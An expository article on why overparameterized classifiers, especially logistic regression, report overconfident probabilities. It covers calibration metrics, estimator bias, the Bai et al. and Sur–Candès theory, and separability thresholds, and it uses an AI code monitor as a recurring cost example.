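# Why overparameterized models report miscalibrated confidence, and what theory predicts about it

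## What calibration means and how it is measured

A probabilistic classifier outputs a probability, such as 0.7 that a scan shows a tumour. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the events occur. For example, among all the cases to which a calibrated model assigns a probability of 90%, the event occurs in 90%. Large neural networks are often miscalibrated, usually because their confidence exceeds their accuracy.

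Miscalibration matters to anyone who has to act on the reported probabilities. For example, an engineer might supervise an AI system that writes changes to a payment server, while a second model, the monitor, reads each change and reports the probability that it is harmless. Checking a change by hand costs $200, and a harmful change that slips through costs $1,000, so checking saves money on average when the chance of harm is above 20%. If the monitor reports 90% for each of 1,000 changes, the engineer lets them all through, expecting to lose about $100,000 instead of spending $200,000 on checks. But if only 75% of the changes are harmless, the loss is $250,000, more than checking them all would have cost. A single harmful change wouldn't reveal the error, because some changes rated 90% would be harmful even if the monitor were calibrated. The engineer can detect it only by comparing the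 reported 90% with the share of the batch that was harmless.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) proves that if a predictor is calibrated, someone who has only its forecasts can do no better, in any decision problem, than to treat them as the true probabilities. If the predictor is miscalibrated, there is some decision problem in which another way of using the forecasts does better.

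### Calibration error, confidence and ECE

Write $f(X)$ for the probability that a model gives to the event $Y=1$ on input $X$. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, define the calibration error at level $p$ as

$$\Delta_p = p - \Pr(Y=1 \mid f(X)=p).$$

For the engineer's monitor, $\Delta_{0.9} = 0.9 - 0.75 = 0.15$. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its most probable answer. The model is overconfident where its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident where it is lower. A positive $\Delta_p$ therefore means overconfidence when $p$ is above one half, but underconfidence when $p$ is below one half. For example, a model that reports 0.1 for events that occur 25% of the time has $\Delta_{0.1} = -0.15$ and is overconfident, because it gives a probability of 0.9 to the event not occurring, which is right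 only 75% of the time. With more than two classes, researchers usually take the highest probability as the confidence and let $Y$ record whether that top answer was correct.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the absolute gap over all the model's predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(X) - \Pr(Y=1 \mid f(X))\bigr|.$$

A model rarely reports exactly the same probability twice, so the inner frequency has to come from groups of similar predictions, called bins. Suppose a model has answered 100 yes-or-no questions:

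| Confidence bin | Cases | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.75 | +0.10 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.15 |

The absolute gaps, each weighted by its bin's share of the cases, sum to 0.004 + 0.005 + 0.010 + 0.020 + 0.060 = 0.099, so the model's confidence is off by about ten percentage points on average. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average confidence. Calibrated predictions lie on its diagonal, and overconfident ones fall below it. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the diagram to a 1920 table in which Hallenbeck sorted six months of rain forecasts into intervals and recorded how often it had rained in each.

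ECE discards the direction of the error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that it splits exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, here 0.095 and 0.004. The total still bounds the worst loss from taking the forecasts at face value. When payoffs range from 0 to 1, Gopalan and Hu put that loss between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE.

### Calibrated, and still useless

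A model can pass this test while giving every case the same probability. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of an image set that is half dogs and half cats, where a model that always answers 0.5 is calibrated but useless. The engineer could likewise buy a monitor that reports a 90% chance that each change is harmless. If 10% of all changes are harmful, this monitor is perfectly calibrated, but following it costs 100 dollars a change. A monitor that picked out the harmful changes would reduce the cost to 20 dollars. The ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently is called discrimination.

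A model can also be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for a particular group. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease model that is calibrated over the whole population but miscalibrated for patients with an uncommon medical history, who are too few to noticeably affect the overall figure.

Theory papers sometimes use "calibration" for something stronger than either property. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) defines "calibration error" as the average squared difference between the reported probability and the true probability for each input. The table below illustrates the difference by comparing three predictors on a hypothetical population in which half of all patients have a 20% risk of a disease and the other half have an 80% risk. The last column gives the Brier score, the mean squared difference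 between forecast and outcome.

| Reported risks | ECE | Squared distance from true risk | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The predictor that reports 0.5 for everyone has no calibration error in the ordinary sense, but a large one in the sense of Wu and colleagues, who measure the distance between the prediction and the true probability for each input. If this distance is small, the average prediction must be close to the average outcome, but the averages can agree even when individual predictions are far off. An upper bound on the pointwise distance therefore also limits calibration error, while a lower bound doesn't carry over, because the distance may come entirely from poor discrimination.

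Kumar and colleagues note that the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a sharpness term, which depends on how well the forecasts separate the cases. In the table, the overconfident predictor scores 0.01 + 0.16, much better than the calibrated predictor that always reports 0.5. A model's loss and accuracy can therefore improve while its calibration gets worse.

### The trouble with bins

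The 0.099 computed above is an unreliable estimate, because one more correct answer in the lowest bin would move that bin's share of correct answers from 0.60 to 0.70. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, separate two sources of bias, finite data and binning, which tend to push the estimate in opposite directions.

Binned ECE is biased upward on finite test sets because it counts chance gaps between confidence and accuracy as positive in either direction, so they don't cancel. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate this bias for a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1. With $K$ equal bins and $n$ test cases, the squared version of binned ECE averages about $K/(6n)$ when it should be zero. For 15 bins and 200 cases that is 0.0125, equal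 to the true squared error of a model that is off by about 11 percentage points everywhere. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same upward bias in a million simulated test sets of 200 cases, with confidence scores patterned on a real image classifier. Binned ECE was systematically large even though the simulated model was perfectly calibrated.

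Binning lowers the estimate because errors of opposite sign within a bin cancel. Merging the two lowest bins of the hand-worked table gives a joint gap of 0.605 − 0.60 = 0.005 and reduces their contribution from 0.009 to 0.001, though the model has not changed. Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the binned error cannot exceed the true one. They also measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins on a VGG16 image classifier whose probabilities they had already corrected on held-out images. Finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

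No bin count suits every case. Roelofs and colleagues find that the best number of bins grows with the sample size and depends on the calibration curve being measured. The choice of binning can affect which correction method is selected. For ten image classifiers, they compared the method each estimate would select with the one selected using their best reconstruction of the true error. Standard binned ECE led to the same choice for three classifiers, and their own variant, which adds bins only as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence, did so for seven. In *Calibrate* (2022), a reliability diagram for a breast cancer classifier changes visibly between 8 bins and 10.

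Even without binning, a tiny change in a model's predictions can change its ECE greatly. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A predictor that reports 0.5 for both is calibrated. If it instead reports 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second, ECE rises from 0 to 0.499, because every case at 0.501 is now a positive and every case at 0.499 a negative. Binned ECE then depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. An even number puts a boundary at 0.5 and yields 0.499, while an odd number puts both reports in one bin and yields 0. A better estimator does not solve the problem. Chatterjee and Barber restate an impossibility result: if a model's outputs cover an interval around one half, then for any estimator of squared ECE there are data distributions on which the estimator's average is wrong by at least about 0.125,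 however large the test set.

These are worst cases, and real classifiers may avoid them. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version of ECE that removes the jumps by adding noise to the model's raw scores. On standard image benchmarks (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), it nearly matched ordinary binned ECE across a range of models. In practice, the reliability of a reported ECE probably depends mostly on sample size. With 10,000 test cases and 15 bins, Chatterjee and Barber's formula gives 0.00025, equivalent to a uniform error of 1.6 points. On such a test set, a reported ECE of ten points reflects real miscalibration, but a one-point difference between two models may well be an artefact.

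### Smooth measures and newer estimators

ECE can also be written as the largest possible average of $w(f(X))\,(Y - f(X))$, where the weight $w$ may be any function with values between −1 and 1. The best $w$ is +1 wherever the prediction is too low and −1 wherever it is too high. One repair, smooth calibration error, allows only weights whose slope never exceeds 1. In the two-input example, ECE needs a weight that jumps from −1 to +1 between 0.499 and 0.501. Without that jump, the error is about 0.0005, which fits the intuition that the predictor is almost calibrated. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that, up to a factor of two, smooth calibration error equals a lower estimate of how far the predictions must move to become calibrated. Unlike ECE, smooth calibration error can be estimated efficiently from samples.

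Smooth calibration error is easy to measure, but it protects decisions less well than the harder-to-measure error does. Suppose we swap the two reports, so that the input labelled 0 gets 0.501 and the input labelled 1 gets 0.499. Smooth calibration error is still tiny, but anyone who acts on whether the forecast exceeds one half is now wrong every time. Gopalan and colleagues show that such examples exist at every level of smooth calibration error, and that adding random noise to the forecasts before acting on them restores a weaker guarantee.

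Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE measures calibration error without bins. It averages each prediction's error with those of its neighbours, using bell-shaped weights, and then takes the mean absolute value of these averages. An algorithm sets the width of the bell. On one dataset, SmoothECE was 0.138, compared with 0.161 using 15 bins. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixes the width at 0.05 to keep its results comparable with older binned ones.

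Two proposals from 2026 address the upward bias in estimates of calibration error. In one, Chatterjee and Barber sort the test cases by predicted probability, multiply each case's error $Y - f(X)$ by that of the next case, and average the products. Neighbours have almost the same predicted probability but independent noise, so the noise averages out and the shared miscalibration remains. On average the result never exceeds the squared ECE, but it can fall well below it if the predictions alternate rapidly between too high and too low along the sorted order.

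Berta and colleagues treat measuring calibration as a prediction problem. They fit a correction to the model's probabilities on four fifths of the test data, then estimate calibration error by how much the correction lowers a suitable loss on the remaining fifth. No correction can improve a calibrated model, and a poor correction to a miscalibrated one lowers the loss too little, so the estimate tends to be too low. They tested 17 estimators on two-class tasks where the true error was known. Most estimators that used the same data for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the variants of their own method. Plain binning with equally many cases in each bin did better than its reputation suggests, and was statistically tied with the default version of the new method for ordinary two-class ECE.

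### Logistic regression and the size of the problem

Predicting miscalibration requires a model simple enough to solve, and logistic regression is the standard choice. It multiplies each of the $d$ numbers that describe an input by a weight, adds the products to get a score $z = w^\top x$, called the logit, and converts the logit to a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 means 50%, a logit of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ means 75%, and a logit of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ means 90%. Since $\ln 9 = 2\ln 3$, a model whose logits are all twice as large as they should be reports 90% when the true probability is 75%. The only problem with the engineer's monitor may be that its weights are twice the right length. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data, would correct this.

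Training picks the weights that minimise the average log loss on $n$ examples. The log loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It is a proper loss, which means its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. If the true probability is 75%, the expected log loss is 0.562 for a report of 75% and 0.655 for a report of 90%. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper loss, because at a true probability of 75% its expected value is lowest for a report of 100%.

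True probabilities minimize the expected value of a proper loss over the whole population, but they need not minimize its average over the $n$ training examples. The gap between these two losses depends on $n$, the input dimension $d$ and the number of adjustable parameters. The last two are easy to confuse because they are equal in plain logistic regression, but a neural network that takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has $d = 3072$ however many million weights it has. A model is overparameterized when it has enough parameters to fit every training label exactly.

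In textbook statistics, the number of weights $d$ stays fixed while the number of training examples $n$ goes to infinity. The estimated weights then converge to the true ones, and the calibration error at any confidence level shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Bai and colleagues point out that in this limit the error is about as likely to be negative as positive, so the theory doesn't predict whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident.

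In the proportional limit, $n$ and $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio $d/n$. Each weight still has a squared error of order $1/n$, but there are $d$ weights, so the total stays of order $d/n$ instead of vanishing. Random variation between samples averages out over the many coordinates, and $\Delta_p$ converges to a fixed value with a definite sign. Either limit can describe a dataset of 2,000 cases with 100 inputs. The textbook limit lets the number of cases per weight grow to infinity, while the proportional limit keeps it at 20, so only the proportional limit retains the error due to having finitely many cases per weight. Bai and colleagues prove that, in this limit, logistic regression is overconfident at every level above one half for Gaussian inputs and small enough $d/n$.

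## Logistic regression with plenty of data

Bai and colleagues prove their theorem under conditions that ought to favour calibration. Each input $x$ consists of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. The labels follow a logistic model with a true weight vector $w_\star$, so $\Pr(Y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(w_\star^\top x)$. The fitted model has the same form, so its probabilities would all be correct if training recovered $w_\star$. Training minimises the average log loss exactly, with no penalty on large weights. The theorem applies in the proportional limit, where $d/n$ approaches a fixed value $\kappa$ and the length of $w_\star$ stays constant.

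For every $\kappa$ up to some threshold and every $p$ between 0.5 and 1, the calibration error then converges to a positive number, which is nearly proportional to $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is small:

$$\Delta_p \to C_{p,\kappa} > 0, \qquad C_{p,\kappa} \approx C_p \cdot \frac{d}{n}.$$

More data per weight reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 cases per weight, reported probabilities above one half are still slightly too high and, by symmetry, those below it are slightly too low. The threshold depends only on the length of $w_\star$, and the proof doesn't give its value.

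The ECE is also proportional to $d/n$ when $d/n$ is small. Bai and colleagues compare this with an earlier upper bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which was looser and did not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. If $w_\star$ has length 1, the constant in their formula is about 0.96, so the ECE is roughly $d/n$. For 2,000 cases with 100 inputs, that is about five percentage points.

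### The error depends on a length and an angle

Suppose the fitted weights $\hat w$ give an input a probability of 90%, so the fitted logit $\hat w^\top x$ is 2.20. The true probability depends on the true logit $w_\star^\top x$, which varies among such inputs. To find the calibration error at 90%, we need the distribution of the true logit among all inputs whose fitted logit is 2.20.

Let $\theta$ be the angle between $\hat w$ and $w_\star$, and split $w_\star$ into a part along $\hat w$, of length $\|w_\star\|\cos\theta$, and a part perpendicular to it, of length $\|w_\star\|\sin\theta$. The fitted logit determines how far $x$ extends in the direction of $\hat w$, namely $2.20/\|\hat w\|$. This fixes the contribution of the parallel part. But the components of a Gaussian vector in perpendicular directions are independent, so the fitted logit carries no information about the rest of $x$.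 The perpendicular part of $w_\star$ therefore adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\|w_\star\|\sin\theta$. Averaging the true probability over this noise gives the formula of Bai and colleagues, in which $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable:

$$\Delta_p = p - \mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta\cdot\sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_\star\|\sin\theta\cdot Z\right)\right].$$

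The formula is exact for any weight vector, however it was obtained. Given $w_\star$, it depends on the $d$ fitted weights only through their length and their angle to $w_\star$.

If the true weight vector has length 2, the fitted one has length 2.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, then the average true logit is $(2/2.5)\times 0.9 = 0.72$ times the fitted logit. An input with a fitted logit of 2.20, which corresponds to 90% confidence, therefore has a true logit of 1.58 on average. The true logit varies around this average with a standard deviation of $2 \times \sqrt{1-0.81} \approx 0.87$. A logit of exactly 1.58 would give a probability of 83%, but averaging over the variation lowers this to 80%, because the sigmoid flattens as it rises. Adding one unit to the logit raises the probability from 83% to 93%, while subtracting one lowers it to 64%. The classifier is overconfident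 by ten percentage points when it reports 90% confidence.

We can separate the two causes by changing one at a time:

| Fitted length | Cosine | True frequency at a stated 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90.0% |
| 2.5 | 1 | 85.3% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 85.0% |
| 2.5 | 0.9 | 79.9% |

The excess length alone causes 4.7 points of overconfidence, and the wrong angle alone causes 5.0. A weight vector of exactly the right length is therefore still overconfident if it points in a slightly wrong direction. With a cosine of 0.9, the best-calibrated length is about 1.6, well below the true length of 2. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, use the same geometry to construct calibrated probabilities from an estimate of the angle. As the alignment worsens, those probabilities must lie closer to the overall frequency of the event.

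The same classifier is overconfident at every level above one half:

| Stated probability | True frequency |
|---|---|
| 60% | 56% |
| 75% | 66% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 99% | 95% |

The gap in percentage points is smaller at 99% than at 90%, but it may matter more, because someone who relies on the stated 99% expects one error in 100 cases and gets almost five.

### Three equations for the fitted weights

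The formula leaves open why training should produce a vector that is too long and points the wrong way. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, answer this for the proportional limit. They show that, taken together, the fitted weights behave like the true weights multiplied by a common factor $\alpha$, plus Gaussian noise. Summed over all the weights, the squared noise approaches a fixed amount $\kappa s^2$, where $s$ measures the noise per weight on a suitable scale. A random vector in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so Pythagoras' theorem supplies the length and the angle. With $\gamma$ for the true length $\|w_\star\|$,

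$$\|\hat w\| \to \sqrt{\alpha^2\gamma^2 + \kappa s^2}, \qquad \cos\theta \to \frac{\alpha\gamma}{\sqrt{\alpha^2\gamma^2+\kappa s^2}}.$$

In the worked example, the fitted vector extends 2.25 units along the true direction and 1.09 units perpendicular to it. Even with no excess along the true direction ($\alpha = 1$), the perpendicular noise would make the vector too long and turn it away from that direction, so unbiased weights would still produce overconfident probabilities.

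The unknowns $\alpha$ and $s$, together with an auxiliary quantity $\lambda$, solve three equations. One way to read them is to take a single training case with label 0 and fit the weights to all the others. These weights give the case some logit $Q_2$, while its true logit is $-Q_1$. If we now add the case to the training set, it pulls its own logit down from $Q_2$ to a value $P$, which balances the loss on this case against the cost of moving the weights:

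$$P = \arg\min_t\left\{\lambda\log(1+e^t) + \tfrac12(t-Q_2)^2\right\}.$$

The size of the pull, $Q_2 - P$, equals $\lambda\sigma(P)$, so $\lambda$ measures how easily one case can change its own prediction. The equations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\kappa^2 s^2 &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[2\sigma(Q_1)\,(\lambda\sigma(P))^2\bigr],\\
0 &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma(Q_1)\,Q_1\,\lambda\sigma(P)\bigr],\\
1-\kappa &= \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{2\sigma(Q_1)}{1+\lambda\sigma'(P)}\right].
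\end{aligned}
$$

Here $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances $\gamma^2$ and $\alpha^2\gamma^2+\kappa s^2$, and covariance $-\alpha\gamma^2$. The factor $2\sigma(Q_1)$ restricts the averages to cases with label 0, and the cases with label 1 follow by symmetry.

The top equation gives the noise in the weights in terms of the average squared pull. The middle one requires the pulls to be uncorrelated with the true logits, since otherwise lengthening or shortening $\hat w$ along $w_\star$ would lower the training loss. The bottom one determines $\lambda$. With more weights per case, the fit can move each case's logit more freely towards its label, even when that label was an unlikely chance outcome.

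Sur and Candès connect the equations to the fitted weights by constructing an iterative procedure, approximate message passing, whose fixed point satisfies the conditions for minimum log loss. A simple recursion in a few numbers tracks the average behaviour of the procedure's weights from step to step, and the three equations describe the fixed point of that recursion.

They report solutions for a true length of $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. Combining these with the length-and-angle formula gives the calibration error:

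| $d/n$ | Cases per weight | $\alpha$ | Fitted length | Cosine | True frequency at a stated 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.17 | 2.82 | 0.93 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.50 | 3.97 | 0.84 | 69% |

With ten cases per weight, the model is therefore about as overconfident as in the worked example. Doubling $d/n$ slightly more than doubles the error, from 9.5 to 20.6 points.

The limit approximates datasets of ordinary size well. Sur and Candès fitted 68,000 simulated datasets at $d/n = 0.1$ for each of three sample sizes. The average estimate of $\alpha$ was 1.1703 with 2,000 cases and 1.1681 with 8,000, compared with a predicted 1.1678. At $d/n = 0.2$, the weights of irrelevant inputs had a standard deviation of about 4.75, far above the 2.66 that textbook theory predicts.

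The inputs need not be independent or Gaussian. *The asymptotic distribution of the MLE in high-dimensional logistic models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2022) extends the theory to Gaussian inputs with arbitrary correlations. Sur and Candès also simulated genetic data, where each input is the number of copies of a gene variant (0, 1 or 2), and the predicted $\alpha$ of 1.499 still matched the results. Li and Sur sketch why the theory should hold for inputs that rarely take extreme values. Calibration depends on only two weighted sums of the inputs, the fitted logit and the true one, and sums of many independent terms are close to Gaussian. The argument is weaker when a few inputs dominate the sums or when extreme values are common.

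### From the equations to $C_p$

The three equations have no closed solution, so Bai and colleagues study them near $\kappa = 0$. There $\alpha$ is approximately $1 + a_0\kappa$ and $s^2$ approaches a constant $s_0^2$, and they derive explicit formulas for $a_0$ and $s_0^2$. Inserting both into the calibration formula and expanding the sigmoid around the stated logit $z = \sigma^{-1}(p)$ gives

$$C_p = \sigma'(z)\,z\left(a_0 + \frac{s_0^2}{\gamma^2}\right) - \tfrac12\,\sigma''(z)\,s_0^2.$$

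The part with the bracket comes from the factor that shrinks the fitted logit towards the true one, and the part with $\sigma''$ comes from averaging over the noise. For the sigmoid, $\sigma''$ is negative above zero, so both parts contribute to overconfidence.

For a true length of 1, the formulas give $a_0 \approx 1.05$ and $s_0^2 \approx 4.84$. At $p = 0.9$, $C_p$ is then about 1.34, of which curvature contributes 0.17. With 100 cases per weight, a stated 90% corresponds to an actual frequency of about 88.7%. With 20 cases per weight, as in the dataset of 2,000 cases and 100 inputs, the formula predicts an error of 6.7 percentage points.

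That dataset would pass a common check on sample size. Sur and Candès cite a rule of thumb that requires at least ten events per input, where an event is a case in which the outcome of interest occurred. If half of the 2,000 cases are events, there are exactly ten for each of the 100 inputs. They conclude that the rule is not valid when the number of inputs is large.

### Why textbook theory misses the direction

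In the textbook limit, the error is equally likely to be positive or negative. This is compatible with a systematic bias towards overconfidence, because the two results concern different parts of the same error.

The calibration error varies by chance because the fitted vector is too long along the true direction in some samples and too short in others. For a true length of 1 and a stated probability of 90%, as before, this random variation has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points with 2,000 cases. The systematic part of the error is $1.34\,d/n$. With two inputs, it is only about 0.1 points, so chance determines whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. With 100 inputs, it is 6.7 points, several times larger than the random part, and nearly every sample produces an overconfident model.

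If $d$ stays fixed and $n$ grows a hundredfold, the random part shrinks by a factor of ten and the systematic part by a factor of a hundred, so the random part dominates in the textbook limit. In the proportional limit, only the systematic part remains. For a real dataset, the systematic part dominates when $d$ is large compared with $\sqrt n$. In this example the two parts are equal at about 17 inputs, far fewer than the 2,000 cases.

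The problem doesn't show up in the training data. If multiplying all the fitted logits by 0.8 lowered the log loss on the training cases, training would already have scaled down the weights. The best multiplier, called the calibration slope, is therefore always exactly 1 on the training set, even when the best multiplier for new cases is much lower.

Bootstrap validation, a standard remedy, may not detect the error either. It refits the model on random resamples of the training data and compares each refit's performance on its own resample with its performance on the original sample. It then subtracts the average difference from the original model's apparent performance. Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, prove that this correction can remain biased in the proportional limit. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct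 cases, so the refit has more weights per distinct case than the original model, and it is tested partly on cases it was trained on. When the inputs carry no information and $d/n$ is small, the true calibration slope is 0 but the bootstrap estimate is about one half. Park and Lee also prove that the estimate is too high for weak but real signals when the classes are balanced.

### When the link function has a different shape

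The sigmoid is a link function, which converts logits into probabilities. Bai and colleagues extend the theorem to any smooth, increasing link that is symmetric around zero, provided the labels follow that link and training uses the matching loss. The formula for $C_p$ stays the same, with the new link in place of $\sigma$.

Its bracket, $a_0 + s_0^2/\gamma^2$, is always positive. After some algebra, this reduces to $\mathbb{E}[(Z^2+1)\,\sigma'(\gamma Z)] > 0$, which holds because the link is increasing. Therefore, only the curvature can change the sign of $C_p$. If the link is concave at the logit $z$ corresponding to $p$ ($\sigma''(z) \le 0$), the model is overconfident at $p$ for all small enough $d/n$. A link that is concave for all positive logits, such as the sigmoid, makes the model overconfident at every $p$ above one half.

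Underconfidence requires a link that curves upwards, so that averaging over the noise raises the true frequency instead of lowering it. This effect also has to outweigh the excess length and the wrong angle. Bai and colleagues give two conditions that are jointly sufficient:

$$\sigma''(z) > \frac{2\,\sigma'(z)\,z}{\gamma^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[Q\,\sigma''(Q)] > 0 \ \text{ for } Q \sim N(0,\gamma^2).$$

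The left condition requires the link to curve upward enough at the given level, and the right condition ensures that training doesn't inflate the weights along the true direction. No link can curve upward for all positive logits, because it has to level off before it reaches 1, so underconfidence at every level is impossible in this setting.

To show that it can occur at some levels, they construct the link

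$$\sigma(z) = \frac12 + \frac{z-\sin z}{4\pi} \quad\text{for } |z| \le 2\pi,$$

which equals 0 below this range and 1 above it. (The formal proof uses a slightly smoothed version.) The curve is almost flat near zero and then steepens. For a true length of 1, the conditions hold for logits between 0 and 0.96, which correspond to probabilities between 0.50 and 0.511.

This band of probabilities is narrow, but about two thirds of all inputs fall in it or in its mirror image below one half. The link is so flat there that the predicted probability is close to 50% for most inputs. Bai and colleagues call the effect weak, and the example is mainly useful for proving that a correct model doesn't guarantee overconfidence. It would be hard to find a practical reason to choose such a link.

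### Simulations and a test on images

Bai and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data with 100 inputs and a true weight vector of length 1. They used 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 400 cases, so $d/n$ ranged from 0.01 to 0.25, and fitted the model to five datasets of each size. The fitted model was overconfident at every ratio, and more so as $d/n$ increased. The average simulated curve almost matched the theoretical one. With the specially constructed link, the model was underconfident at confidence levels between 0.50 and 0.51, as predicted.

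These simulations go beyond the theorem, whose proof covers only small $d/n$ and infinitely large $d$. They don't test the assumption of Gaussian inputs, because Bai and colleagues calculated each fitted model's calibration error from the length-and-angle formula, which relies on that assumption.

They tested real images from the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The training set had 25,000 images with 3,072 numbers each, so $d/n$ was about 0.12. A five-class version of logistic regression was overconfident on the 5,000 test images, especially where its confidence was high. This result is hard to interpret on its own because real photographs don't follow a logistic model of pixel values, so the overconfidence might come from using the wrong model.

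To remove that possibility, Bai and colleagues treated the fitted classifier as the truth. They used its probabilities to draw a random new label for every training and test image, then trained a second classifier on the new labels. The second classifier had exactly the right form for its data, but it was even more overconfident than the first. A classifier can therefore be overconfident on these images even when the model is correct. Both training losses levelled off well above zero, so neither classifier had memorised its labels.

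The direction of the error seems to hold beyond the theorem's assumptions, since neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and pixel values are not Gaussian. The experiment provides less evidence about the error's size, because the theorem gives no value of $C_p$ for five classes.

### What follows for overparameterized models

The theorem shows that a logistic model of exactly the right form is overconfident even when it has far more cases than weights and can't fit every label. Overconfidence therefore doesn't require memorisation, which is a common explanation for it in neural networks. A network with enough parameters to memorise the training labels can then keep lowering the loss by enlarging its weights. An engineer who replaces a large network with a small logistic model can't assume that the logistic model's probabilities are calibrated.

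The theorem doesn't show that overparameterization is harmless. It covers only small $d/n$, the number of weights per case, and within that range the error grows with $d/n$. Plain logistic regression has one weight per input, so the theorem doesn't apply to a network that gains parameters while its inputs stay the same.

The result also depends on training without a penalty. Bai and colleagues note that a penalty on the squared length of the weights generally reduces the calibration error, as long as it shortens $\hat w$ without turning it too far from $w_\star$. The three equations have a solution only if the training classes overlap. If a linear rule can separate them, the log loss has no minimum, so there is no finite $\hat w$ whose length and angle could be calculated.

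## Logistic regression that fits every training label

Training data are separable when some weight vector $w$ makes $w^\top x$ positive for every case with label 1 and negative for every case with label 0. Scaling up such a $w$ raises the probability that the model assigns to every training label, so the log loss keeps falling towards zero without reaching it.

### When the classes become separable

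Logistic regression can usually fit any set of labels when it has at least as many inputs as cases, because it then has at least $n$ weights to satisfy $n$ equations, one per case. Separation begins with fewer inputs than that, because a separating rule only has to get the sign of each logit right.

The simplest case is a dataset whose labels are coin flips, unrelated to the inputs. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) starts from Cover's classical result that, as the number of cases $n$ and the number of inputs $d$ grow together, such data are almost certainly separable if $n < 2d$ and almost certainly not if $n > 2d$. By Cover's counting argument, the probability that a finite dataset is separable equals the probability of at most $d-1$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin. With 2,000 cases, it is about 1% for 950 inputs, 50%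 for 1,000 and 99% for 1,050.

A real signal makes separation easier, because the true direction already puts most cases on the correct side. Candès and Sur calculate the new threshold for Gaussian inputs and logistic labels. If the classes are balanced and the true weight vector has length $\gamma$, the data become separable when $d/n$ exceeds

$$h(\gamma) = \min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(tV - Z)_+^2\bigr].$$

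Here $V$ measures how far a case lies on the correct side along the true direction (negative if the case has the less likely label), $Z$ is an independent standard Gaussian variable, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero.

The formula comes from geometry in $n$ dimensions, one for each training example. The inputs that carry no signal span a random subspace. The data are separable if adding a multiple of the signal to some vector in this subspace makes every coordinate positive. The vectors that can be made positive this way form a cone, and a random subspace almost certainly intersects a cone once its dimension passes a sharp threshold. That threshold is the average squared distance from a random Gaussian vector to the cone, which is $n\,h(\gamma)$.

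With no signal, the formula gives a threshold of 0.5, which is Cover's value. The threshold is about 0.44, or 2.3 cases per input, for a true length of 1, and about 0.345, or 2.9 cases per input, for a true length of 2. It falls to zero as the signal grows without limit. Candès and Sur simulated 50 datasets of 4,000 cases for each setting and found the boundary between separable and overlapping data where the formula predicted.

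Unbalanced classes lower the threshold too. If 90% of the labels are the same and the inputs carry no information, separation begins at $d/n = 0.255$. A monitor trained on 2,000 reviewed changes, 200 of them harmful, could therefore separate the two classes perfectly with about 510 meaningless inputs. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the sharp threshold to many other models with two outcomes and to elliptical input distributions, which include the Gaussian.

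### Weights that grow without limit

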